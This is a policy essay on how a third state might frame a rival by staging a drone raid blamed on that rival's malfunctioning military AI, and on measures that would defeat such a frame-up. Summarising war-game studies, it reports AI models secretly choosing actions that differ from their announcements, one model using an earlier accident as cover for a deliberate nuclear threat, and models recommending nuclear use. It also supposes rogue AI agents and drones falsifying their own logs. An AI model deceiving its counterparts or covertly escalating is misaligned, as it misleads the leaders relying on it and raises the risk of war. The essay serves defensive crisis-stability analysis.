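Singer argues that no government is likely to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Opponents could manipulate such a system by feeding it false data, and there has never been a nuclear war between two armed states to train it on. American law calls for keeping a human involved, and in 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch. Singer thinks politics matters more than any of this. Elected leaders would face public outrage if they handed over the decision, and authoritarian leaders hate to share power. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from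 the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions.

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use. If they keep this promise, C can't start a nuclear war by deceiving a machine alone. It must also deceive a leader, who can ask questions and make phone calls.

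But the leader may have to rely on the machine's output. A reader replied to Singer that leaders would surely consult an AI adviser with instant answers and more knowledge than any human, at least as one adviser among several. The reader also doubted that humans would keep control of retaliation, since the Soviet Union built a partly automated retaliation system, Dead Hand, in the 1980s. Singer concludes that AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, miscalculation and shorter decision times.

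The promises also cover only nuclear weapons. B would probably respond to a drone raid with conventional weapons, and armed forces are much more willing to use AI with those. Singer describes how the United States and Israel used AI to find and strike thousands of targets in their 2026 war with Iran. C could start a conventional war with the help of AI, and human leaders could then escalate it to a nuclear war.

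### What the experiments have tested

The closest experiment is the simulation in *AI Arms and Influence*. Three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

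The simulation sometimes replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure, a misunderstanding or an unauthorised attack. The chance of this was between 5 and 15 percent for nuclear-level actions. Only the player whose action had changed knew that it was an accident. At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks were accidents. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen something slightly less extreme. Players also found uses for their accidents. Claude, for example, reasoned that an earlier accident might provide cover for a nuclear threat it was now making on purpose.

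The players tended to treat their rivals' accidents as deliberate. This was usually a reasonable guess, because at least 85 percent of nuclear-level actions were deliberate and players had no wreckage or flight records to examine. But if B's AI adviser had the same tendency, C would lose less by disguising its raid as a malfunction, because the adviser would probably treat it as a deliberate attack anyway.

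One of the players, GPT-5.2, was cautious in games without a deadline and never won against another model. With a deadline, it won three quarters of its games, and its highest action in each game rose from a median of 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. Still, B could test an AI adviser in calm conditions, find it restrained and get very different advice in a crisis.

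Jensen and colleagues tested more situations in less depth. They collected 380,560 answers to questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about nuclear escalation. In the nuclear scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models recommended this most often when advising North Korea. For three models, the share also rose when the researchers added sentences saying the country's survival was at risk and mentioning a nuclear strike as an option. A forger who made the radar's destruction look like the start of an invasion might have a similar effect, but the researchers did not vary who had attacked or how certain the attacker's identity was.

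*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) tested which facts make an AI model favour military intervention. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, rated its support for intervention from 0 to 100 in 640 versions of five scenarios, 100 times each. The average rating was about 35. Strong public support for a war raised the rating by about 26 points, and a good chance of victory raised it by about 23. A closing window of opportunity usually made little difference on its own. If newer models react the same way, C could influence B's AI adviser by angering B's public. Chupilkin varied seven facts, but doubt about who was responsible was not one of them.

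There is less evidence about people. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier U.S.-China war game in which AI models could be more aggressive than human national security experts. In a RAND exercise, human players had to deal with an attack by a rogue AI, but not with an attack faked to look like one.

None of these experiments tests a false-flag attack. Such a test would need at least three players, one of whom could secretly attack in another's name. The victim would need evidence to examine and the option to wait. Researchers could then measure how often the victim blames the wrong player, and whether an AI adviser makes that mistake more or less likely.

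### Minutes, days and months

Faster investigation may not help, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose C has made a mistake that B's investigators will eventually find, and they have the same chance of finding it each hour until they do. Finding it takes them ten days on average without AI and two days with it. The table shows the chance that they find the mistake before B responds.

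| How long B waits | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.07% | 0.35% |
| 1 day | 10% | 39% |
| 3 days | 26% | 78% |
| 30 days | 95% | Over 99.9% |

AI makes the investigation five times as fast, but that is almost useless if B responds within ten minutes. During those minutes, AI-run forces mostly help C, because the drones carry no crew to question, A can't yet say what its machines did, and B's automated weapons may already be firing. C gains much less from the confusion if B has automated only its defences and its leaders can safely wait.

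Over the next few days, the outcome depends heavily on the records from A's drones. If A can collect them quickly and B can check them, they may clear A before B retaliates. If the drones are lost or the records look unreliable, A's honest uncertainty can make it seem guilty. Similar software in many countries' drones also helps C, since B may not be able to tell whose machines it is looking at.

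After weeks or months, investigators probably gain the advantage. They can test any software they have recovered, compare millions of records and trace payments, and someone working for C may reveal the operation. But if B's automated weapons sank A's patrol ship on the first night, proof that C staged the raid will not settle what B owes A for the ship and its crew.

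## Would an attack blamed on a rogue AI lead to war?

B's leaders would believe in a runaway AI more readily than in an unprovoked attack by A, but if they have time to choose a response, C's cover story would also give them less reason to go to war. They might even ask A to help them stop the drones.

### The catalyst's dilemma

C faces a trade-off in choosing whether to make the raid look like a deliberate attack by A or a malfunction of A's AI. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose B goes to war in 40 percent of cases when it decides that A ordered the raid, in 5 percent when it decides that A's AI went rogue, and never when it suspects a third party.

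| How C stages the raid | B decides A ordered it | B decides A's AI went rogue | B suspects a third party | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a deliberate attack | 30% | 10% | 60% | 12.5% |
| As a malfunction | 20% | 60% | 20% | 11% |

Staging a malfunction is much safer for C, because B suspects a third party only a third as often. It also hardly lowers the chance of war, which is still 11 percent. But 8 of those 11 percentage points come from cases in which B rejects the malfunction story and decides that A ordered the raid. If B always believed the story, the chance of war would be only 5 percent.

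These results depend heavily on how often B would go to war over a malfunction. If B went to war in 20 percent of the cases in which it blamed a rogue AI, the chance of war would be 20 percent after a staged malfunction and 14 percent after a staged attack, so C would have no dilemma.

### Striking A or asking for its help

If A ordered the raid, a quick strike by B might destroy weapons that A was about to use, though A could hit back. Asking A for help would then be a mistake, because it would give A time to prepare and show A what B's radars had detected.

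If A's AI went rogue, a strike by B might kill the engineers and destroy the control stations that could stop the drones. B has a lot to gain by asking A for help, because A can ground its fleet, send a shutdown command or tell B how to jam the drones' navigation. But A may stall to protect its military secrets, or may not know how to stop the drones either.

Suppose C staged the raid to start a war between A and B. If B strikes A, C gets the war it wanted. But if B asks A for help, A can compare its flight records with B's radar tracks, which could ruin C's plan.

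B therefore benefits from asking for help in two of the three cases, and it doesn't need to know which of the two it is in. If B wrongly believes there was a malfunction, it will contact the government best placed to correct the mistake. But B has to be fairly confident that A didn't order the raid before sharing radar data with a rival.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has put people in a position much like B's. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. Participants played the cabinet-level officials who advise the American president on national security. Each run had 11 to 14 participants. Of the 50 people who took part, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. One group was all officials,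 while another had one official and 11 analysts.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

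The players' advice in the first turn depended on who they thought was responsible. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to act before China could move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while seeking close cooperation with it.

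C faces the same difficulty, because a government that blames a rogue AI may want to work with the rival it would otherwise have confronted. However, the players had an easier choice than B would. The agents had attacked many countries, and nothing in the scenario marked them as Chinese, so China could be a fellow victim. C's drones, by contrast, look like A's and have hit only B, so B may find it harder to cooperate with A.

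Players in all four runs also worried about further attacks, and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. Doubt about the culprit can have the opposite effect. The Republic of Agora (2025) republished a report on a different set of cyberattack games, in which players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure a government was behind the attack. One speaker wanted to "stall for time, yet take forceful action". B would probably feel both pressures on the night of the raid.

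The RAND players looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was guilty. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. B could take similar steps at home without accusing anyone, but it would still need A to ground A's drones.

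The players also asked for capabilities that they thought the United States lacked. They wanted to be able to analyse an attacking AI quickly, find out who owned it and tell whether the attack was an accident. They wanted to be able to shut down particular machines with the help of the companies that make and run them, and to have secure communications and backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. They asked for ways to attack a rogue AI, options for deterring states that might exploit the crisis, and a back channel to China. They wanted detailed plans for all this before a crisis, including rules of engagement for fighting an AI and messages for the public. In the two runs that discussed these messages, players could not agree on what to ask of civilians, since people who smashed suspicious machines might destroy some that the country needed.

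Four small groups of Americans can't show how governments in general would behave. Smith and colleagues report the main themes of the discussions but don't count how many players favoured each response, and they changed the scenario slightly between runs. The exercise also had a real rogue AI and no forger, and in the second turn the organisers correctly told the players who was responsible. Future runs may let players trace the attack quickly. A run in which the trace led to the wrong country would be a better test of C's plan.

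### RAND's later exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a second report from the same series, describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic, and several states and groups race to acquire similar weapons. Although the release was accidental, participants still had enemies to worry about. They had to consider what level of provocation would justify escalation, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

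The European exercises are more relevant to blame. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so it could not act against the company without admitting its own failure. The officials also had no reliable way to assess the model themselves and depended on what the developer chose to tell them.

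A's government would have a similar reason to play down a fault in its drones, and B would depend on A's account of them. The European officials also debated whether to share intelligence about the threat with potential adversaries. B would have to decide the same thing before showing A its radar data. The officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

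### Retaliation for accidents

Rivals have had serious accidents without going to war. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that came down in Pakistan. It killed nobody, and Pakistan demanded a joint investigation but did not retaliate. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the United States called it a mistake. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, notes that the bombing led to a diplomatic crisis even though the two countries were on comparatively friendly terms and China's military was much smaller. He thinks a similar incident might start a war today. In both cases, the owner admitted the weapon was its own, but A's leaders could not honestly do that until they had checked.

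An accident may be harder to forgive if it involves AI. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, surveyed American national security experts about accidents in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. The experts thought retaliation was more justified if the weapon was AI-enabled than if only humans operated it. A government might therefore get less sympathy for a malfunctioning drone than for a deranged bomber pilot like the one in Kahn's example.

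The comparison was between two kinds of accident, so it doesn't show whether the experts would have been more forgiving of an AI accident than of a deliberate attack. The experts were also less willing to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. B's leaders might therefore hesitate if an AI had analysed the intelligence against A.

According to *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), most studies of the public conclude that people blame AI systems more than other machines but less than they blame other people. They also blame a machine more if it seems highly autonomous than if somebody is supervising it. Blame directed at a drone may not help A much, because it leaves open whom B's government should punish, and A is the obvious target.

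C might also make the cause of the attack matter less by doing more harm. The World's *Ladder Theory Part II* (2022) describes an experiment by Leal and Musgrave on how the public wants to respond to cyberattacks. People chose harsher retaliation as the harm increased, especially when there were deaths, and they treated billions of dollars of economic damage much like several deaths. The attacker's stated reason and the kind of target mattered less. If people react to malfunctions in the same way, a raid that killed fifty of B's citizens could lead to demands for revenge even if everyone believed that A's AI had acted alone. But the result may not carry over, because a reason for attacking is different from evidence that nobody decided to attack.

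Destroying only machines would probably provoke B less than killing people would. In Lin-Greenberg's war games, participants retaliated less aggressively for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft (summarised in The Forge's *Autonomous and automated weapon systems and traditional dynamics conflict escalation*). Losing an unstaffed radar may be more like losing a drone, though B needs the radar to detect missiles.

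In two war games at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, the players were on the side that owned the faulty AI, as A would appear to be. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised the American president during a crisis near Taiwan. A new American AI weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. The teams' responses depended on whether China then tried to escalate or to keep the status quo. Earlier in the game, the researchers had varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training, but neither significantly affected the teams' choices. If A's leaders behaved similarly, B's first reaction to the raid could strongly affect what A did next.

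Keating played the other game as a senior Chinese commander. His group turned on a ship-defence AI that had been 95 percent accurate in tests, and required it to get human approval before firing. It malfunctioned anyway, fired on an American ship and killed several soldiers. American politicians called for retaliation, and the United States came close to a formal alliance with Taiwan. The organisers had scripted this reaction, so it shows what they considered plausible, and an American team might have chosen differently.

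None of these studies compares an ordered attack, a human accident and an AI accident that do the same damage, so we can't use them to estimate the numbers in C's gamble. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes the evidence on AI and escalation as nascent at best, and suggests that leaders who are aware of AI's risks could be more cautious about using it.

### How the frame-up could still bring war

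B may accept that nobody ordered the raid and still hold A responsible for its machines, as the experts in Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's survey seemed inclined to do. Suppose B demands compensation and access to the drones' software. A may refuse to reveal its secrets or to apologise for something it increasingly doubts its drones did. B's public would then see A's government as careless and uncooperative. In July 1914, Austria-Hungary demanded that its officials take part in Serbia's inquiry into the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Serbia accepted most of the other demands but refused that one, and Austria-Hungary declared war three days later. Austria-Hungary already wanted a war, but a government that didn't want one could still find it hard to back down after making such a demand publicly.

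War is more likely if B doesn't believe there was a malfunction. Governments have reasons to distrust such explanations. India first blamed its stray missile on a technical malfunction, but five months later it dismissed three officers for not following procedures. China never accepted the American explanation for the Belgrade bombing.

C could make B less likely to believe the malfunction story by waiting for a crisis in which A might want to blind B's radar. In the invented example, B decided that A had ordered the raid in 20 percent of cases. If a crisis raised this to 50 percent, the chance of war by this route alone would rise from 8 to 20 percent. Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, counts it as catalytic war when a third party deliberately escalates an existing crisis between two nuclear powers. The malfunction story would still be useful to C as a fallback,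 because any of B's analysts who didn't think A's leaders had ordered the raid could blame A's AI instead of looking for C.

B might also attack A without thinking that A meant any harm. If B expects more drones to go out of control and doesn't trust A to stop them, it may bomb the drones' hangars or control stations. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, players in all four runs wanted to attack the rogue AI but weren't sure how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. The AI in that scenario had spread worldwide, whereas the supposed rogue AI in B's case is on A's military bases.

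A's drones are working normally, so A would see such a strike as a surprise attack on its armed forces. If B destroyed only parked drones, A might respond mildly, as the players in Lin-Greenberg's games did when they lost drones. But if the control stations also served A's missiles or aircraft, A could fear that B was preparing a larger attack. B would presumably ask A to ground the fleet before striking, so this route to war depends on A refusing, replying too slowly or failing to convince B that it had complied.

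C could also repeat the raid, because B may forgive one malfunction but not three. Suppose B never considers a third party, and after the first raid thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it was a malfunction and a 20 percent chance that A ordered it. A says it has fixed the fault. B thinks there is a 10 percent chance of another raid if the first was a malfunction, and a 60 percent chance if A ordered it. After a second raid, B should be 60 percent sure that A is ordering the attacks. If A again says it has fixed the fault and a third raid follows, B should be 90 percent sure.

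B may also remember a broken promise for longer than the raid itself. In the simulated crises of *AI Arms and Influence*, the players' memory of old moves faded, except when a rival had gone far beyond its stated intentions. Kenneth Payne, who designed the simulation, based this exception on research into human memory. If A promised that its drones would stay on the ground and a dozen of them then appeared to bomb a second radar, B's leaders would probably remember it for a long time too.

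But a second raid could also expose C. If A has grounded its fleet and let B's observers count the drones, another raid by what look like A's drones would suggest that somebody else is flying them, or that A has drones it didn't declare. Without that inspection, the same raid would make it look as if A had lied about grounding its fleet.

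## What can states arrange beforehand so that a frame-up fails?

A and B could hardly negotiate an inspection of A's drone hangars on the night of the raid, so they would have to agree beforehand on who may enter, what the inspectors may look at and which office to call.

Diplomats call such arrangements confidence-building measures. In *AI and International Security*, a 2023 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas describes them as flexible tools for reducing mistrust between states or preventing escalation. Older examples include verification, limits on military activity and exchanges of information. Puscas maps the risks of AI and leaves new measures to later discussions. Johnson suggests some in NTI's *Risky Business*, an account of a seminar on his book. He wants governments to talk more about AI and perhaps agree on limits to it. He also wants them to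 add authentication codes to nuclear command systems, along with safeguards that contain the effects of errors.

A and B can't easily stop being rivals, so A will remain a plausible culprit. But they can give themselves more time, talk to each other, collect better evidence and make a frame-up more dangerous for C.

### Giving B time to wait

Schelling's remedy for haste was to build forces that could survive a first strike. To be able to wait, B also needs a backup for the radar it has just lost, such as a mobile radar or a satellite that covers the same approaches. B's leaders can then see for themselves whether missiles are following the drones.

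B can also decide in peacetime which of its weapons may fire without a human order and how much evidence it needs to hold A responsible for an attack. Its guns may need to shoot down drones automatically, but a person should have to decide that the evidence against A meets that standard before B fires at A's ships or bases.

An enemy who knows that B will wait may feel freer to attack. Schelling acknowledged in Air & Space Forces Magazine that if a country seems able to fight a war with restraint, its enemy may expect to suffer less if it starts one. He thought this argument was valid but not necessarily decisive, because he also wanted to deter an enemy who might attack out of fear after an accident or somebody's mischief. That enemy is less likely to panic if it expects a careful response.

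If B waits before retaliating, how much deterrence it loses depends on whether it still retaliates in the end. Suppose destroying the radar is worth 10 to A, and retaliation would cost A 30. A has no reason to attack as long as it expects retaliation more than a third of the time. Public anger fades, so waiting might lower that chance from 90 percent to 60, which is still enough to deter A. B could therefore promise to punish whoever was responsible without promising to do it quickly. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, committing to a response in advance deters attackers, but threatening A does nothing to deter C.

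A might still try small attacks and call them accidents. A and B could discourage this by agreeing that each will pay for any damage its machines do, whatever the cause. Countries already have such a rule for objects that fall from space. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million.

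After the raid, A could deposit the price of a radar with a neutral bank and get the money back if the drones turned out to be C's. B's government could show its public the deposit, and A would not have to admit responsibility.

### A line to the rival

The United States and the Soviet Union already had a hotline when they agreed in 1971 to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war. They also agreed to report signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if it could create such a risk. A and B could likewise agree to report "unexplained" incidents. B could then report its wrecked radar without accusing A, and A could report missing drones without admitting that they had attacked anyone.

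The United States and China have begun to set up something similar for AI. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents and hold talks on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

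As of 17 November, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel, which incidents the two countries would report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

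The White House statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the incidents "SI incidents", after Donald Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese statement calls them AI incidents. Neither term makes clear whether a stray military drone would count. The memorandum between the armed forces might cover drones better, but the one-page Chinese summary of the summit gave few details.

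The two countries may have very little time to use the channel. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese experts whose meetings help inform official talks. They said that if an AI interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyberattack, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

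States that have a hotline also don't always use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. India and Pakistan had a military hotline in March 2022, when a stray Indian missile landed in Pakistan, but India did not publicly acknowledge the launch until two days later, after Pakistan had announced it.

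The Paris Call, which governments and AI companies first signed on 9 November 2026, is broader but looser. Its signatories commit to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They see value in classifying incidents the same way and promptly sharing information about serious cyber incidents and "AI control incidents". They promise only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

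Six governments signed the Paris Call at first, and others can still join, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). The Dutch government's list of signatories has nine, including France, Britain and Japan but not the United States or China. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French group, thinks the Call lacks enforcement power.

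The Call does not mention armed forces, but it could help with incidents like the one in July. OpenAI and Hugging Face have both signed it. If they had already agreed on how to describe an attack by AI agents and been required to search their own systems when they heard of one, OpenAI might have found its agents sooner.

A duty to report an out-of-control AI works only if its owner knows it is out of control, and A might not know for a day. The rivals could agree on deadlines for partial answers. A might have ten minutes to acknowledge B's message, an hour to order its drones to land and a day to count them. B would then expect the reply "We are checking" and have less reason to treat it as a confession.

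A guilty state can use the same channel to lie. A could warn B that some of its drones were out of control and then attack with them. B should therefore use A's messages mainly to arrange steps it can check. If A says it has grounded its fleet, B can watch the airfields.

C could also forge a message in which A admits losing control of a dozen drones, which would support C's story better than any wreckage. To avoid a repeat of the 2008 hoax call, A and B could use codes and require the recipient to confirm every message on a second line.

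### Observers and standing down together

In February 1960 the American secretary of state, Christian Herter, suggested that during a major crisis observers could help verify that neither side was preparing a surprise attack. Schelling developed the idea in Air & Space Forces Magazine later that year. Each country would have people ready to go and look at whatever the other invited them to see, then report home. The host would have a motive to show them enough to convince them. A could open its drone hangars to B's observers while keeping them away from its missile bases.

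Schelling admitted that observers might help an enemy target a country's weapons or learn when they were out of action. But he thought two governments in a dangerous emergency might accept inspections they would normally refuse, as long as both accepted them. These inspections would be hard to design in advance for every emergency, so he wanted people and equipment that could adapt.

Schelling also worried about how a crisis would end. Suppose the raid leads both A and B to put their forces on high alert. Neither can then easily surprise the other, but whichever relaxes first gives the other a chance to attack. Staying on alert is dangerous too, because accidents become more likely and more alarming. Schelling called the solution "synchronized relaxation" and wanted each side to think beforehand about a schedule that both could accept.

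A could, for example, remove the batteries from half its drones while B sent half its missile boats back to port. Each would check the other's step before taking the next. Just parking the drones would not reassure B much, since they could take off within minutes. B could promise in return not to bomb the drones' control stations while the fleet was grounded. Generous and colleagues similarly want governments to agree on rules for attacking AI infrastructure. They also recommend sharing information about how states deploy AI, though they consider all such measures imperfect.

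### Records that support a denial

A would deny the raid whether or not it was guilty, so its denial needs support from records that a guilty A would find hard to produce. But flight records also show how many drones A has, where they patrol and how often they break down, so even an innocent A has good reasons to keep them secret.

An agreement made in peacetime can change what B learns from A's response. Suppose B is 80 percent sure that A's drones carried out the raid, and a guilty A could produce convincing records only 10 percent of the time. An innocent A would produce them 50 percent of the time without an agreement and 90 percent of the time with one. If A produces the records, B should then be about 44 percent sure that A's drones did it without an agreement, and 31 percent sure with one. If A doesn't produce them, B should be about 88 percent sure without an agreement, and 97 percent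 sure with one.

| | A produces convincing records | A does not |
|---|---|---|
| Without an agreement | 44% | 88% |
| With an agreement | 31% | 97% |

Under the agreement, convincing records help A more, but missing records also hurt it more. An innocent A that lost some drones in a storm could look almost certainly guilty. It should therefore report such losses when they happen, before anyone accuses it.

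A can also keep its records secret until they are needed and still prove that it hasn't rewritten them. Every hour, it could run them through a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one entry in the file produces a different string, and it is impractical to work backwards from the string to the file. A would add random data to the records before hashing them, so that B could not test guesses about their contents, and then give the string to a neutral country. After a raid, A would reveal only that night's records, and B could check that they produced the same strings. The neutral country could also keep a sealed copy of the records, in case somebody found a weakness in the hash function.

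A matching string shows that A has not changed the records since it sent the string, but they may have been false from the start. A's leaders could have prepared false entries if they had planned the raid, but if A's AI had gone rogue, they would not have known there was anything to hide. The records are therefore better at ruling out a malfunction than a secret order, unless the drones falsified their own logs. This makes the records useful against C, whose story is that A's AI malfunctioned.

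Sharing sensor data raises the same secrecy problem. B's full radar recording would help A trace the drones, but it would also show A what B's radars can't see. B could share only the last few minutes of the drones' flight, or give the full recording to a neutral country that would answer specific questions from both sides.

Rivals have shared warning data before. Around New Year 2000, when people feared that computers would misread the date, Russian and American officers watched American missile-warning data together in Colorado. Later that year the two countries agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

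Joint investigations also need preparation. After a South Korean warship sank in March 2010, South Korea brought in experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden. About eight weeks after the sinking, the investigators blamed a North Korean torpedo. North Korea denied it and offered to send its own inspectors, but South Korea refused to admit them. The foreign experts gave the findings more weight with South Korea's allies, but North Korea could still dismiss an investigation it had no part in.

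A and B could agree in advance that the accused state's experts may watch every test and keep some samples, but may not block the report. This would not stop a guilty A from arguing about the results for months. The rivals would have to choose the neutral investigators carefully, because one of them might come from C. They could pick several laboratories in peacetime and, after an attack, send parts of the wreckage to at least two countries.

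### Making the plan more dangerous for C

Generous and colleagues point out that an aggressor is unlikely to hold back unless it thinks it might get caught. In the gamble used earlier to illustrate Kobe's theory, C's chance of ruin rose sharply once B took time to investigate. B and its allies could make C's plan even less attractive by promising to keep investigating for years, even if war had already begun.

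States haven't punished false flags very severely so far. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian officers over cyberattacks that included the one on the Winter Olympics, but had little prospect of arresting them. A and B could instead promise that both would penalize anyone who framed one of them for attacking the other. They might threaten to cut off trade with C, seize its property and hold it liable for any retaliation its deception caused.

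A and B could promise to punish any third party, C, that frames A for an attack on B. This threat may not deter a desperate state or an armed group, and A and B may not dare to carry it out if C has nuclear weapons. It would also give a guilty A a new reason to plant evidence that C had framed it. B should therefore demand proof against C at least as strong as the proof it would demand against A.

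Keeping copies of military AI away from C would make tampering and imitation harder. A could encrypt the software on its drones, limit how many people can copy it and give each drone a slightly different version, so that a stolen copy could be traced to its source. A captured drone should erase its AI model but keep an encrypted log, because erasing its whole memory could destroy the record that would have proved A innocent.

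These precautions would do little against an impostor who needs only a drone of the right shape and some idea of how A's drones fly. They could also backfire if C stole a copy, because B would be more certain that only A could have used it. A would then have to tell B about the theft promptly, which few armed forces would want to do.

### From the first hour to the first week

Suppose A and B have adopted these measures before C's raid. In the first hour, B's guns fire at the drones, but none of its weapons fire at A's patrol ship. B's spare radar shows no incoming missiles. B's duty officer reports an unexplained attack to A, and A confirms on the second line that the message is genuine. A replies that its leaders gave no order, that it does not know whose drones they were and that it is telling its own drones to land. B keeps its forces ready and takes the no-regret steps at home that players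 in RAND's exercise suggested. The wreckage is still burning and nobody has opened any records, so B's decision to wait depends on its spare radar, the limits on its weapons and A's quick reply.

By the end of the first day, A has counted its drones and found two missing, both of which it had reported lost in a storm in March. The neutral country confirms that A's flight records match the strings it received that night. B's observers visit the hangars and find the remaining drones where the records list them. If A had ordered the raid, its first message might have been the same, but A would now have to fake the records and the hangars or refuse to show them.

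Over the first week, two laboratories examine the wreckage and find batteries that A never bought. A third country's radar recording shows the drones leaving a cargo ship. A and B take their forces off alert in stages, and investigators start looking for the ship's owner. The investigators may not have identified C by the end of the week, but B no longer has much reason to attack A.

If C had taken control of A's real drones instead, the first day would go much worse for A. The count would show a dozen drones missing, the flight records would show them leaving A's base, and B's observers would confirm both. The money A had deposited could go to B, which might calm B's public for a while. To clear A, the investigators would have to find evidence in the recovered drones of an order that A's headquarters never sent, or of false navigation data, and that could take longer than a week. B would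 have to keep waiting while its best evidence still pointed to A.
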